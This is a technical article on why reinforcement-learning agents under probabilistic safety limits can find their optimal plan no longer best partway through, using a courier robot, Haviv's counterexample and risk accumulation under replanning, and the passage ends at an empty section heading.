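# Whether AI agents with probabilistic safety limits abandon their own plans

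## Safety limits stated as probabilities, and what it means to keep a plan

An agent with a probabilistic safety limit tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the probability of harm, or the average amount of harm, below a fixed number. Engineers use such limits because requiring zero harm often leaves a machine with no permitted actions. A drone in gusty wind, for example, can make a collision unlikely but cannot rule it out. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with a method that accepts both kinds of limit.

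An agent of this type can compute the best plan that respects its limit, start to carry it out, and partway through calculate that a different plan is now better. This can happen even though its goals are the same and nothing has happened that the plan did not provide for. Economists call this general problem time inconsistency. In control theory, Moshe Haviv published a small example in 1996 of a constrained problem whose best plan stops being best partway through.

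### The agent and its reward

Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, …, T. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state by chance. The probabilities of the move depend only on the current state and action. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. A policy, or plan, is a rule that says what the agent will do in every situation it may reach. The expected reward of a policy π is

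$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the symbol E with subscript π stands for the average over everything chance might do while the agent follows π.

Adding a limit on a second quantity, such as harm, produces a constrained Markov decision process. There are many ways to write the limit, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ones. The survey also uses a discount factor to shrink later rewards and costs, but short tasks can do without one.

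### Four ways to write the limit

Let c(s, a) be the cost, in harm, of taking action a in state s. An expected-cost constraint puts a ceiling d on the average total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

For example, a limit on average cost might allow a warehouse robot to knock into shelves twice per shift. Wachi and colleagues list this among the most popular types of limit, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward. An algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary problem without a limit. The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of cost. However, an average hides the spread. A robot that knocks two shelves every shift has the same average as one that knocks none for 99 shifts and 200 in the hundredth.

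A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any time during the whole task. If U is the set of unsafe states, it reads

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(s_t\in U \text{ for some } t\le T\right)\le\delta.$$

A drone with a probabilistic safety limit might have to keep its probability of hitting anything during the flight to 0.05 or less.

A stagewise chance constraint applies to each step separately:

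$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in U)\le\delta_t\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Here the drone might have to keep the probability of being outside its corridor at or below 0.001 at each second of the flight. Control engineers favour this form for tasks that never end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy could meet a joint limit (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*). For tasks that end, Schmid and colleagues consider a guarantee on the whole trajectory more meaningful.

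The almost-sure limit leaves no room for chance at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)=1.$$

An infusion pump that must never exceed a patient's maximum daily dose, whatever the readings are, has an absolute safety limit. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) points out that guaranteeing absolute safety generally makes controllers very conservative, and that it may be impossible for any controller if the disturbances have no upper bound.

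### How much the same number permits

A limit of 0.10 means quite different things in these formulas. One inequality, the union bound, connects three of them:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\;\le\;\sum_{t}\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in U)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The left side counts a mission once if any of its steps are unsafe, while the right side counts every unsafe step. So an agent that keeps its expected number of unsafe steps below δ also keeps its joint probability of harm below δ, often well below it. If a boat drifts into a forbidden zone on 5 trips in 100 and stays there for ten steps each time, its joint probability of harm is 0.05 and its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Mestres and colleagues make the general point that a suitable cost can guarantee the joint limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

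A limit on the joint probability of harm can be written as a limit on expected cost if the state includes one extra bit recording whether harm has already occurred. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and 0 to every other step, which makes the expected cost exactly equal to the joint probability. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) uses this method to treat both kinds of limit together, because both raise the same problem with keeping a plan.

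Stagewise limits are a poor guide to the risk of a whole mission. If each of 100 steps has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the mission risk is 0.01 when the same 1% of missions are unsafe at every step, but about 0.63 when the steps are independent. Wang and Gros derive from the union bound that equal stagewise limits must be no more than (1 − S)/N to guarantee a safety probability of S over a mission of N steps. For 100 steps and S = 0.90, the limit is 0.001 per step, and it is lower for longer missions.

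A reward-maximising agent tends to use up the harm its limit allows. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little control effort as possible. Under the standard joint chance constraint, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery, because a failed run took little effort, and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. When the researchers counted only the effort of successful runs, their average fell from 21.8 to 19.7. An agent under the standard constraint treats its limit as a budget, which is one reason it matters how the agent accounts for that budget later on.

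### Bellman's principle and time consistency

Without a limit, none of this threatens the plan. The reason is the principle of optimality, which the mathematician Richard Bellman stated in the 1950s: whatever the first state and the first decision are, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that results. As an equation, with V<sub>t</sub>(s) for the best expected reward obtainable from step t onward in state s,

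$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\left\{\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\right]\right\},\qquad V_{T+1}(s)=0.$$

In dynamic programming, the agent solves the last step first, for every possible state, then the step before it, and so on back to the start. At each state, the plan prescribes the action that attains the maximum. The equation does not depend on how the agent arrived in s, or on what would have happened had chance sent it elsewhere. The underlying idea is that the optimal policy solves the problem at the initial state and also at every state reachable from it, which Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) describe as almost axiomatic in the field in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

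This property is called time consistency. Let π = (π<sub>0</sub>, …, π<sub>T</sub>) be a best plan for the problem that starts at step 0. The plan is time consistent if, for every later step t and every state s that the plan can reach at t, the remainder (π<sub>t</sub>, …, π<sub>T</sub>) is still a best plan for the problem that starts at t in s. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, use a slightly stronger definition that also covers unreachable states. Informally, they say that the original strategies "do not have to be questioned later on". They show that plans from ordinary dynamic programming are time consistent. With a limit on an expectation at the final step, plans that depend only on the usual state are not time consistent.

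The definition depends on what "the problem that starts at t in s" means. For reward, the only sensible reading is to maximise what is still to come. For a safety limit, somebody has to decide which number applies at t. Carpentier and colleagues (2010) keep the original number at every later step, and they call this a "(naive) modelling choice" because the way a decision maker sees the limit may change over time. It is also the easiest choice to make without noticing, for example by writing "crash probability at most 0.10" into the code of a planner that runs afresh at every step.

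### What does not count as abandoning a plan

Agents often do things that look like a change of plan. Some of these are nothing of the sort.

A policy covers every situation, so an agent that responds to news may just be following it. A driver who decides in the morning to take the bridge if it is open and the tunnel otherwise, and who then takes the tunnel, has kept the plan. The confusion comes from writing plans as lists of actions. Carpentier and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who fixes, at the outset, a series of decisions about a stock. A disturbance leaves the stock at an unexpected level, the manager solves the problem again, and the new decisions differ from the old. Had the manager worked out a rule from stock levels to decisions, that rule would still be optimal. (If the manager discovers that the model was wrong, say because disturbances are twice as frequent as assumed,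 then solving again corrects an error, and that is a different matter too.)

An agent's goals can also change, which gives it an obvious reason to want a new plan. An operator may lower the crash limit from 0.10 to 0.05 halfway through a task, or further training may give the agent a new reward function. People's tastes change over time too, and the economist Robert Strotz modelled planning under such changes in the 1950s.

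An agent with a safety limit can be time-inconsistent even when nothing surprises it and its goals stay the same. Its reward function, limit and correct model are unchanged, and it has reached a state that its plan covered, with the probability the plan assigned. Yet when it re-solves, computing a new best plan from its current situation, the old plan is now inferior or breaches the limit. A practical test is to record, before the agent starts, what the policy prescribes in state s, then have the agent re-solve when it reaches s, using the same reward function, limit and model, and check whether the old prescription is still among the best.

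How much an inconsistency matters depends on how the agent handles it, and the literature distinguishes three kinds of planner. A naive agent re-solves the problem at every step without foreseeing that it will do so again. A precommitted agent fixes its plan at the start, and some mechanism holds it to that plan. A sophisticated agent cannot bind itself, so it predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it would carry out, which economists call consistent planning. On a time-consistent problem, all three do equally well, and their behavior can differ only in how they break ties.

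### The courier

A courier robot with one delivery to make shows the difference between them. The weather is stormy or clear with equal probability. The robot sees the weather, then chooses to travel slow or fast.

| Weather | Speed | Crash risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Slow | 0.04 | 4 |
| Storm | Fast | 0.09 | 6 |
| Clear | Slow | 0.02 | 4 |
| Clear | Fast | 0.12 | 10 |

The rewards are expected values that already include the loss from a possible crash. The operator instructs the agent to maximise expected reward while keeping the probability of a crash at or below 0.10.

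A policy names one speed for storms and one for clear weather, so there are four. Before the coin lands, a policy that travels at speed x in a storm and y in clear weather satisfies the limit if

$$\tfrac12\,p(\text{storm},x)+\tfrac12\,p(\text{clear},y)\le 0.10,$$

where p is the crash risk in the table. Its expected reward is the same kind of average. A courier that re-solves after seeing the weather, with the limit unchanged, has only one speed left to choose, and it compares the crash risk of that speed directly with 0.10.

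Only one step of the task carries any risk, and the courier can crash at most once, so the expected-cost, joint and stagewise limits are all equivalent to the inequality above when assessed before the start. The example therefore doesn't depend on which of these limits the operator intended. An almost-sure ban on crashes would rule out every row of the table.

The courier does not randomise unless stated otherwise. This restriction is artificial, since agents under probabilistic limits can often do better by randomising. In a toy problem from their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues require safety with probability at least 0.25 and offer two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and always ends badly, while the second has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. Always choosing the second gives a safety probability of 0.50, twice the required level. Tossing a fair coin between the two gives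 exactly 0.25 at an expected cost of 0.5, and it is the only optimal policy. More generally, the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues shows that a random choice between two deterministic policies, made once at the start, is enough to reach an optimum under a joint chance constraint, provided the policies can use the one-bit record of past harm.

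## Why a constrained plan stops looking best partway through

Before the weather is known, the courier's four policies have these crash risks and rewards:

| In a storm | In clear weather | Crash risk | Expected reward | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.03 | 4 | Yes |
| Slow | Fast | 0.08 | 7 | Yes |
| Fast | Slow | 0.055 | 5 | Yes |
| Fast | Fast | 0.105 | 8 | No |

The best policy within the limit is to travel slow in a storm and fast in clear weather.

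Now suppose the courier sees the weather and re-solves with the same 0.10 limit. In a storm, the fast speed has a crash risk of 0.09, which is within the limit, and earns 6 instead of 4, so the courier speeds up. In clear weather, the fast speed has a crash risk of 0.12, which is over the limit, so the courier slows down and earns 4 instead of 10. Both choices reverse the plan. A courier that always re-solves earns 5 on average with a crash risk of 0.055, while one that keeps to the plan earns 7 with a risk of 0.08.

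The plan fails in a storm because another speed now earns more, although the planned speed is still within the limit. In clear weather, it fails because the planned speed breaches the limit.

One might suspect that the ban on randomising causes this. Without the ban, let p be the probability that the courier goes fast in a storm and q the probability that it goes fast in clear weather. Seen from the start,

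$$\text{reward}=4+p+3q,\qquad \text{risk}=0.03+0.025\,p+0.05\,q.$$

Going fast earns 60 units of reward per unit of risk in clear weather (3 divided by 0.05), but only 40 in a storm. The courier therefore plans to always go fast in clear weather (q = 1) and uses the remaining 0.02 of risk to go fast in a storm with probability p = 0.8. This plan earns 7.8 and reaches the risk limit exactly. If the courier re-solves after seeing the weather, it always goes fast in a storm, earning 6, and goes fast in clear weather with probability 0.8, earning 8.8, for an average of 7.4. Randomising reduces the loss from re-solving from 2 to 0.4, but the courier still departs from its plan in both kinds of weather.

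### The other branches drop out of the average

Call each situation that chance can produce a branch. From the start, the risk of a plan π is

$$\text{risk}(\pi)=\sum_{b}P(b)\,\text{risk}_b(\pi_b),$$

where P(b) is the probability of branch b and π<sub>b</sub> is the part of the plan that deals with it. Expected reward has the same form. An agent without a limit can maximise each term of the reward separately, because a better choice in one branch takes nothing away from another. A limit on the total risk ties the branches together. The courier can afford a risk of 0.12 in clear weather because its risk in a storm is only 0.04, which brings the average down to 0.08. Once the courier sees a clear sky, the storm has probability zero and its 0.04 drops out of the sum. The courier then compares 0.12 on its own with 0.10.

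Risk that the agent has already survived drops out of its calculation in the same way. Once the agent has come safely through a dangerous stretch, it no longer counts the branch in which it crashed there.

This also gives the weather forecast an odd influence. The courier sees the weather before it picks a speed, so without a limit the forecast could not affect its choices. With the 0.10 limit and no randomising, it does:

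| Probability of a storm | Best speed in a storm | Best speed in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Fast | Slow |
| From 1/4 to 2/3 | Slow | Fast |
| 2/3 or more | Fast | Fast |

A courier that re-solves after seeing the weather solves the same problem with a storm probability of 0 or 1. The original forecast of 1/2 fell in the middle row, but neither of these values does.

Carpentier and colleagues' 2010 paper gives a general version of this explanation by rewriting the problem in terms of the probability distribution over states instead of a single state. Without a limit, the expected total is linear in that distribution, so the agent can find the best action for each state separately, and the states' probabilities affect only the plan's value. A limit acts like an added penalty that is zero if the plan complies and infinite if it doesn't. This penalty isn't linear in the distribution,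 so the best action in one state can depend on how likely the other states are. When the agent observes its state and solves the problem again, it replaces the distribution the plan was made for with one that assigns all the probability to the observed state.

The inconsistency comes from maximising expected reward while holding expected harm under a fixed ceiling. Neither measure causes it alone. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) cites an earlier result by Osogami and Morimura that a problem can be time-inconsistent even when its objective and constraint are both time-consistent measures.

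### The price of risk changes

Another way to see the effect is to replace the limit with a price of risk, the Lagrange multiplier λ. In a storm, the courier then compares 4 − 0.04λ for slow with 6 − 0.09λ for fast, and slow wins if λ is above 40. In clear weather, it compares 4 − 0.02λ with 10 − 0.12λ, and fast wins if λ is below 60. At a price of 50, both planned choices are therefore best:

| Weather | Slow, at a price of 50 | Fast, at a price of 50 |
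|---|---|---|
| Storm | 2 | 1.5 |
| Clear | 3 | 4 |

When the courier re-solves in a storm, the limit allows it to go fast, so the penalty on risk falls to zero and it goes fast. In clear weather, the limit rules out going fast, though slow would be the better choice only if the penalty were at least 60 per unit of risk. The courier loses reward because it takes risk where a unit earns 40 and refuses risk where a unit earns 60.

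Carpentier and colleagues (2022) show that the penalty needed to meet a probability limit depends on where the agent starts. In their example, a dam manager sells electricity over 12 periods and must finish with the reservoir at level 10 or higher with probability 0.90. An algorithm adjusted the penalty for missing this target until the plan just met the requirement. With the reservoir starting at level 10, it settled on a penalty of 62.405, and the plan met the target in 90.3% of 10,000 simulated runs. When the researchers started the same plan at period 3 with the reservoir at level 5, it met the target 83.3% of the time. A manager who re-solved the problem at that point and still required 0.90 would need a higher penalty, and hence a different plan.

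The first plan's 0.90 was an average over everything that could happen from the start, including bad runs in which the reservoir fell to 5 early on, so the lower figure does not contradict it.

### Haviv's counterexample

The agent in Haviv's example makes only one decision. The task never ends, so reward and harm are long-run averages per step. From the starting state x, the agent moves with equal probability to Chain 1 or to a state y. A chain is a group of states that the agent never leaves once it enters. At y, the agent chooses action a, which leads to Chain 2, or action b, which leads to Chain 3.

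| Chain | How the agent gets there | Share of steps in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, from x | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | Action a at y | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3 | Action b at y | 0.10 | 20 |

The limit is that the expected share of steps in bad states must not exceed 0.125. From x, the two possible plans give

$$\tfrac12(0.20)+\tfrac12(0.05)=0.125\ \text{ for } a,\qquad \tfrac12(0.20)+\tfrac12(0.10)=0.15\ \text{ for } b.$$

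The agent has to plan on a. It cannot mix in any b, because a already uses the whole limit. Once the agent reaches y, however, the shares are 0.05 and 0.10. Both are below 0.125 and b earns twice as much, so an agent that re-solves at y takes b.

Compared with a, b offers 10 more units of reward for 0.05 more harm, or 200 units of reward per unit of harm. Evaluated from x, the penalty per unit of harm must be at least 200 to keep the agent on a, but evaluated from y, the penalty is zero.

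Haviv published the example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), whose abstract states the general conclusion that a limit on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Because the policy is unique, the agent cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different optimal plan at the start. Unlike the re-solving courier, which lost reward but stayed within its limit, an agent that takes b at y exceeds its limit, with an expected share of 0.15 calculated from the start.

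### What remains of Bellman's principle

Chong and colleagues analysed Haviv's example and argued that a form of Bellman's principle survives. They express the limit as room to spare. Let k(s, a) be the limit minus the harm at one step, which in Haviv's example is 0.125 in a safe state and −0.875 in a bad one. Let V<sup>π</sup>(x) and W<sup>π</sup>(x) be the expected long-run averages of r and k when the agent starts at x and follows π. The limit is then W<sup>π</sup>(x) ≥ 0. A policy π\* is optimal from x if there are a price μ, a number V\*(x) and a bounded function L\* such that:

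1. π\* respects the limit: W<sup>π\*</sup>(x) ≥ 0.
2. The price is not negative: μ ≥ 0.
3. The price is zero unless π\* uses up the limit exactly: μW<sup>π\*</sup>(x) = 0.
4. At every state s that π\* reaches from x,

$$V^*(x)+L^*(s)=\max_a\left\{r(s,a)+\mu\,k(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[L^*(s')\mid s,a\right]\right\}.$$

5. At each of those states, π\* picks an action that attains the maximum.

Condition 4 is Bellman's equation for an agent whose reward is reduced by μ for each unit of harm. The function L\* measures how much better one state is than another, since totals are infinite in an endless task. Averaging condition 4 over many steps cancels the L\* terms and leaves V\*(x) ≥ V<sup>π</sup>(x) + μW<sup>π</sup>(x) for any policy π. A policy within the limit has W<sup>π</sup>(x) ≥ 0, so it cannot earn more than V\*(x), and condition 3 ensures that π\* earns exactly that.

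The courier's plan without randomising has a risk of 0.08. This leaves 0.02 of the limit unused, so a risk penalty of 50 violates condition 3. We can use that penalty to prove that the plan is optimal for a limit of 0.08. The plan is also optimal for a limit of 0.10, but only because no other policy has a risk between 0.08 and 0.10. The randomised plan uses the full 0.10 and satisfies condition 3 with a penalty of 40.

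Conditions 4 and 5 hold at every state the plan reaches, so they continue to hold, at the same price, when the agent arrives at some later state y. Condition 1 can fail, because the plan may not respect the original limit when the calculation starts at y. Chong and colleagues repair this by changing the limit. If X<sub>t</sub> is the agent's state at time t and y is a state it can reach at that time, then the rest of π\* is optimal from y under the limit W<sup>π</sup>(y) ≥ C<sub>y</sub>(x), where

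$$C_y(x)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[W^{\pi^*}(X_t)\mid X_t\ne y\right]\frac{P(X_t\ne y)}{P(X_t=y)}.$$

This quantity, called the residual slackness, measures how far the other branches are above or below the limit, scaled by how likely they are compared with y. In Haviv's example, Chain 1 exceeds the limit by 0.20 − 0.125 = 0.075 and both probabilities are 0.5, so C<sub>y</sub>(x) is 0.075. The limit at y therefore tightens from 0.125 to 0.05. Only action a meets this limit, so the agent keeps its plan.

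The theorem does not cover this example. Condition 4 requires the same V\*(x) in every chain, which here means −0.075μ = 10 + 0.075μ, and that holds only if μ is negative. But a shorter argument gives the same limit. If the share of bad steps after y is w, the share from x is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5w, which stays within 0.125 exactly when w ≤ 0.05. If another continuation from y earned more within that limit, the agent could have included it in its plan at x, and the original plan would not have been best.

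The same calculation works for the courier. Holding the clear-weather part of the plan fixed gives a storm limit of (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.12)/0.5 = 0.08, and holding the storm part fixed gives a clear-weather limit of (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.04)/0.5 = 0.16. With these limits, the courier chooses slow in a storm and fast in clear weather, as planned. But a policy that used both limits in full would have an average risk of 0.12, above the overall limit of 0.10, because both limits include the same 0.02 that the plan leaves unused.

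So Bellman's principle still holds in the sense that, at every state the plan can reach, the rest of the plan is optimal for a problem with the same rewards and an adjusted limit. An agent that uses the adjusted limit at each state has no reason to change its plan. Chong and colleagues point out that the usual wording of the principle does not require the later problem to be the same as the original.

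They also doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, who thought b was the sensible choice at y. At y the agent can no longer enter Chain 1, so it seems strange that harm there should rule out an action. The adjustment can also make the limit extremely loose in a very unlikely branch, as in their "squander or save" example about a lottery winner.

Consistency with an adjusted criterion is by itself a weak reason to adopt that criterion, because it is easy to obtain. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that for any policy that no other policy beats uniformly, one can construct later measures of risk that make it time consistent. The residual limit has a better justification, because if the agent respects it at y and follows the plan everywhere else, the original limit holds from x. Whether an operator should want this depends on what the limit is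 for. If 0.125 is a promise about a fleet of machines that all start at x, then b breaks the promise. If it is meant to protect whoever is near a machine at y, then a gives up half the reward for protection the operator did not require.

### Tasks with a target and a danger zone

Haviv's example is multichain, meaning that it has several chains that the agent can enter but never leave. Many safety problems have the same structure. In a reach-and-avoid task, the agent has to reach a target without entering an unsafe set. A delivery, for example, ends when the parcel arrives or when the robot crashes, and the robot can't go from one ending to the other. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) point out in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* that such tasks are multichain by definition. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*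 (2026) also formulates the task as a constrained multichain problem.

According to Misra and colleagues, research on learning under constraints instead commonly assumes a single chain, as with a warehouse robot that keeps circulating through the same aisles. In that case the long-run share of bad steps is the same from every starting point, so a plan that meets the limit at the start meets it everywhere, and the inconsistency disappears. Results that rely on this assumption do not carry over to a robot that can crash and never recover.

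Misra and colleagues restate Haviv's example as a reach-and-avoid task. The shares of bad steps become probabilities of hitting an unsafe set, and the agent minimises a cost, which is 20 for a and 10 for b. They propose solving the task as a game in which the agent picks an action in each state and an opponent picks the penalty on risk there. At y, both actions have probabilities below the limit of 0.125, so the opponent's best choice is a penalty of zero, and the agent takes b because it has the lower cost. Misra and colleagues conclude that b is optimal at y and that Bellman's principle holds.

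But b has a risk of 0.15 from the start, which exceeds the limit. The equation Misra and colleagues solve for the starting state includes the 0.10 of risk from Chain 1, but it includes the risk beyond y only through the weight on risk at y, which is zero. Their definition of the problem applies the limit at every state where the agent is still acting, including the start, and only a meets it at both the start and y. They defend the choice by saying it makes no sense to consider Chain 1 once the agent is at y. They also object to the residual limit because a safety guarantee should not change with past outcomes. These arguments support a limit that counts only the risk from the current state onward, but they don't show how to meet the limit that the example started with.

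### When the plan stays best

If the limit never restricts the agent's choices, the problem is effectively unconstrained and the agent keeps its plan. But a plan that meets the limit on average can still exceed it in one branch. If the operator raises the courier's limit to 0.11, the courier can plan to go fast in all weather, because the average risk is 0.105. When it sees a clear sky, however, the risk of going fast is 0.12, which exceeds the limit, so it slows down. The inconsistency disappears only when the limit reaches 0.12, the highest risk in any branch.

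A fixed penalty for risk also removes the problem. If the operator subtracts 50 from the courier's reward per unit of crash risk and sets no limit, ordinary dynamic programming applies. The courier goes slow in storms and fast in clear weather, no matter when it calculates. However, the operator no longer directly controls the total risk. With a penalty of 50, the crash risk is 0.08 under the original forecast, but if storms become rare, the same choices bring it close to 0.12.

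A limit that must hold on every path can also work, because it doesn't average over branches, so no branch's contribution can drop out later. If such a limit applies to long-run frequencies, a plan that complies from the start also complies from every state it can reach, and any improvement the agent finds later would have been allowed in the original plan. Haviv preferred limits of this kind for that reason. In his own example, however, no policy satisfies such a limit, because chance can send the agent to Chain 1, where the share of bad steps is 0.20.

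A small example in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows how much reward an agent can lose when a safety limit applies in each branch instead of on average. The agent needs a safety score of at least 1/2. It can take a safe route, with a score of 1 and no reward, or it can gamble. The gamble leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can obtain a score of 1 and a reward of 1, or to a state where both are 0. If the limit applies to the average, the agent gambles, and its expected reward is 1/2. If the limit applies in each branch, the agent can't gamble because the bad outcome would violate the limit, so it takes the safe route and earns nothing.

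When harm adds up over a finite task, the agent also has to keep track of how much has already accumulated. Suppose an infusion pump has a daily maximum of 10 units and has given 6 by noon. If it replanned then with a fresh limit of 10, it could give up to 16 units that day. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a problem with a limit on total discounted loss that must hold with certainty can be converted into a standard Markov decision process and solved with dynamic programming.

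An agent can abandon its plan even when the expected harm of every continuation is limited. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study limits that keep the expected future cost after any history below a bound set by the current state. Suppose the bound is 0.10 everywhere. An agent incurs a cost of 0.05 now and next chooses between an action with a cost of 0.04 and a more rewarding one with a cost of 0.09. At the start, it must plan to take the first action, because 0.05 + 0.09 exceeds the bound. One step later, the 0.05 no longer counts, so the more rewarding action is allowed and looks better than the planned one, which also still complies. Consistent with this, Gan and Mandal found that policies based only on the current state can do strictly worse than policies that take the history into account.

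### Discounting and variance

Economists usually illustrate time inconsistency with discounting. Suppose an agent divides a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t, and can have 10 at step 10 or 15 at step 11. At step 0 these are worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait. At step 10 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10 instead. With exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same factor for each step of delay, the ranking never reverses. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that exponential discounting gives time-consistent problems and that other forms generally do not.

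That reversal does not depend on chance, and both options are available throughout. The agent ranks them differently as they come closer. The courier, by contrast, always prefers the higher reward, but seeing the weather changes which speeds its limit permits.

A limit on variance is more similar to a probabilistic safety limit. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) describes how Bellman's principle fails for an investor who wants a high average return with little spread. The usual response is to commit to a strategy that later stops being optimal. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on variance. In the first stage, an agent pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. If it then pays 10 in either case, its total is 10 or 20, with a mean of 15 and a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to pay 20 if it first paid 0 and 10 if it first paid 10, so that the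 total is always 20. This plan wastes 10 units whenever the first payment is 0. But once the agent has paid 0, no uncertainty remains, so if it re-solves the problem, it pays 10 instead of 20.

This happens for much the same reason as with the courier: the right choice after a lucky start depends on what would have happened after an unlucky one. But a fixed price does not help here. Suppose the agent has no limit and minimises its mean cost plus half the variance. Paying 10 after either start scores 15 + 12.5 = 27.5, while paying 20 after a lucky start scores 20, so the agent still plans to waste money and then changes its mind. An expected cost is an average of separate costs, so at a fixed price the agent can choose the best action in each branch independently. Variance includes the square of the average total, so the best action in one branch depends on the costs in the other, whatever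 the price.

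## What replanning does to the safety guarantee

The weather courier earns less reward when it replans but stays within its safety limit, while the agent in Haviv's example exceeds its limit when it replans. The outcome depends mainly on whether the agent has already faced some of its risk before replanning.

### When re-solving costs only reward

All of the courier's risk comes after it sees the weather. When it re-solves, it picks a speed with a crash risk of at most 0.10, whatever the weather, and an average of numbers that are each at most 0.10 can't be more than 0.10. With δ for the limit,

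$$\text{risk}=\sum_b P(b)\,\text{risk}_b\;\le\;\sum_b P(b)\,\delta=\delta.$$

If a chance event only reveals which branch the agent is in, an agent that applies the original safety limit in every branch also meets that limit from the start. Re-solving the plan in each branch can lower its reward but can't make it exceed the limit.

This argument requires every branch to have an option within the limit. In Haviv's example, Chain 1 has no such option, so the plan has to stay well below the limit in the other branch to compensate. An agent that replans in that other branch no longer stays well below the limit.

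Stagewise limits survive re-solving for a similar reason. Suppose that at every step the agent picks an action whose probability of leading to an unsafe state is at most δ, given the current state. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}\in U)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}\in U\mid s_t,a_t)\right]\le\delta.$$

The agent can re-solve any number of times without breaking this limit, as long as it always has such an action. But staying within the limit doesn't keep the risk of the whole mission below δ.

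### Fresh allowances add up

Suppose the courier has to cross an icy bridge and then drive down a hill. The bridge has a crash risk of 0.08 at any speed. On the hill, driving faster earns more but raises the risk of a crash. The probability of a crash on the whole trip must not exceed 0.10.

The courier reaches the hill only if it survives the bridge, which happens with probability 0.92. Its risk on the hill, h, therefore has to satisfy

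$$0.08+0.92\,h\le 0.10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h\le\frac{0.02}{0.92}\approx 0.0217.$$

It plans to drive down at the speed with a risk of 0.0217. Once it is across the bridge, however, the 0.08 is in the past. If it re-solves with the same limit of 0.10, it compares the risk on the hill alone with 0.10 and speeds up until the two are equal. From the start, the crash risk is now

$$0.08+0.92\times 0.10=0.172.$$

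Over 1,000 such trips, an operator should expect about 172 crashes instead of 100, even though the courier calculated a risk of no more than 0.10 both times it planned.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a racetrack. A car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph. Both curves are safe at 70 mph. With a risk limit of 10%, the car plans to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph. If it gets through the first curve and replans with the same limit, it takes the second at 90 mph. The total risk from the start is then 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19%.

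With more steps, the total keeps growing. If an agent spends a full fresh allowance e at each of N steps, it survives each step with probability 1 − e, so its risk over the whole task is

$$1-(1-e)^N.$$

For e = 0.05 and N = 10, the formula gives about 0.40, eight times the limit the operator set. It doesn't require the steps to be independent, because e is the probability of harm at a step given everything that has happened so far. It assumes that at every step the agent can use up the whole risk allowance at once and gains by doing so. An agent with only one dangerous stretch to cross can't accumulate risk this way, however often it replans. The formula is therefore a worst case for an agent whose every new plan has a total risk of at most e.

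A designer might try to prevent this by giving the agent a smaller limit over a shorter stretch of the task. Suppose a mission has 100 steps and a limit of 0.10, and the agent plans 10 steps ahead with a limit of 0.01. Spread evenly, that would be a risk of 0.001 per step, but Huang and colleagues show that the agent can take the whole 0.01 risk on the first step and plan to be careful for the next nine. After one step it plans again with a new limit of 0.01 and can do the same thing. If it does this at every step, the risks add up to 1.0, ten times the intended total, and the probability of at least one crash is about 0.63.

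Replanning did not push the collision rate above the limit of 0.01 when Huang and colleagues simulated a truck meeting another vehicle at a junction. Over 1,000 trials, a planner that re-solved every second with a fresh limit had a collision rate of 0.001, while one that kept its first plan had a rate of 0.007. The re-solving planner was often more cautious than necessary because its predictions ignored what it would observe later. The junction also contained only one risky event, so the low collision rate is not evidence against risk accumulating over several.

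### Model predictive control and recursive feasibility

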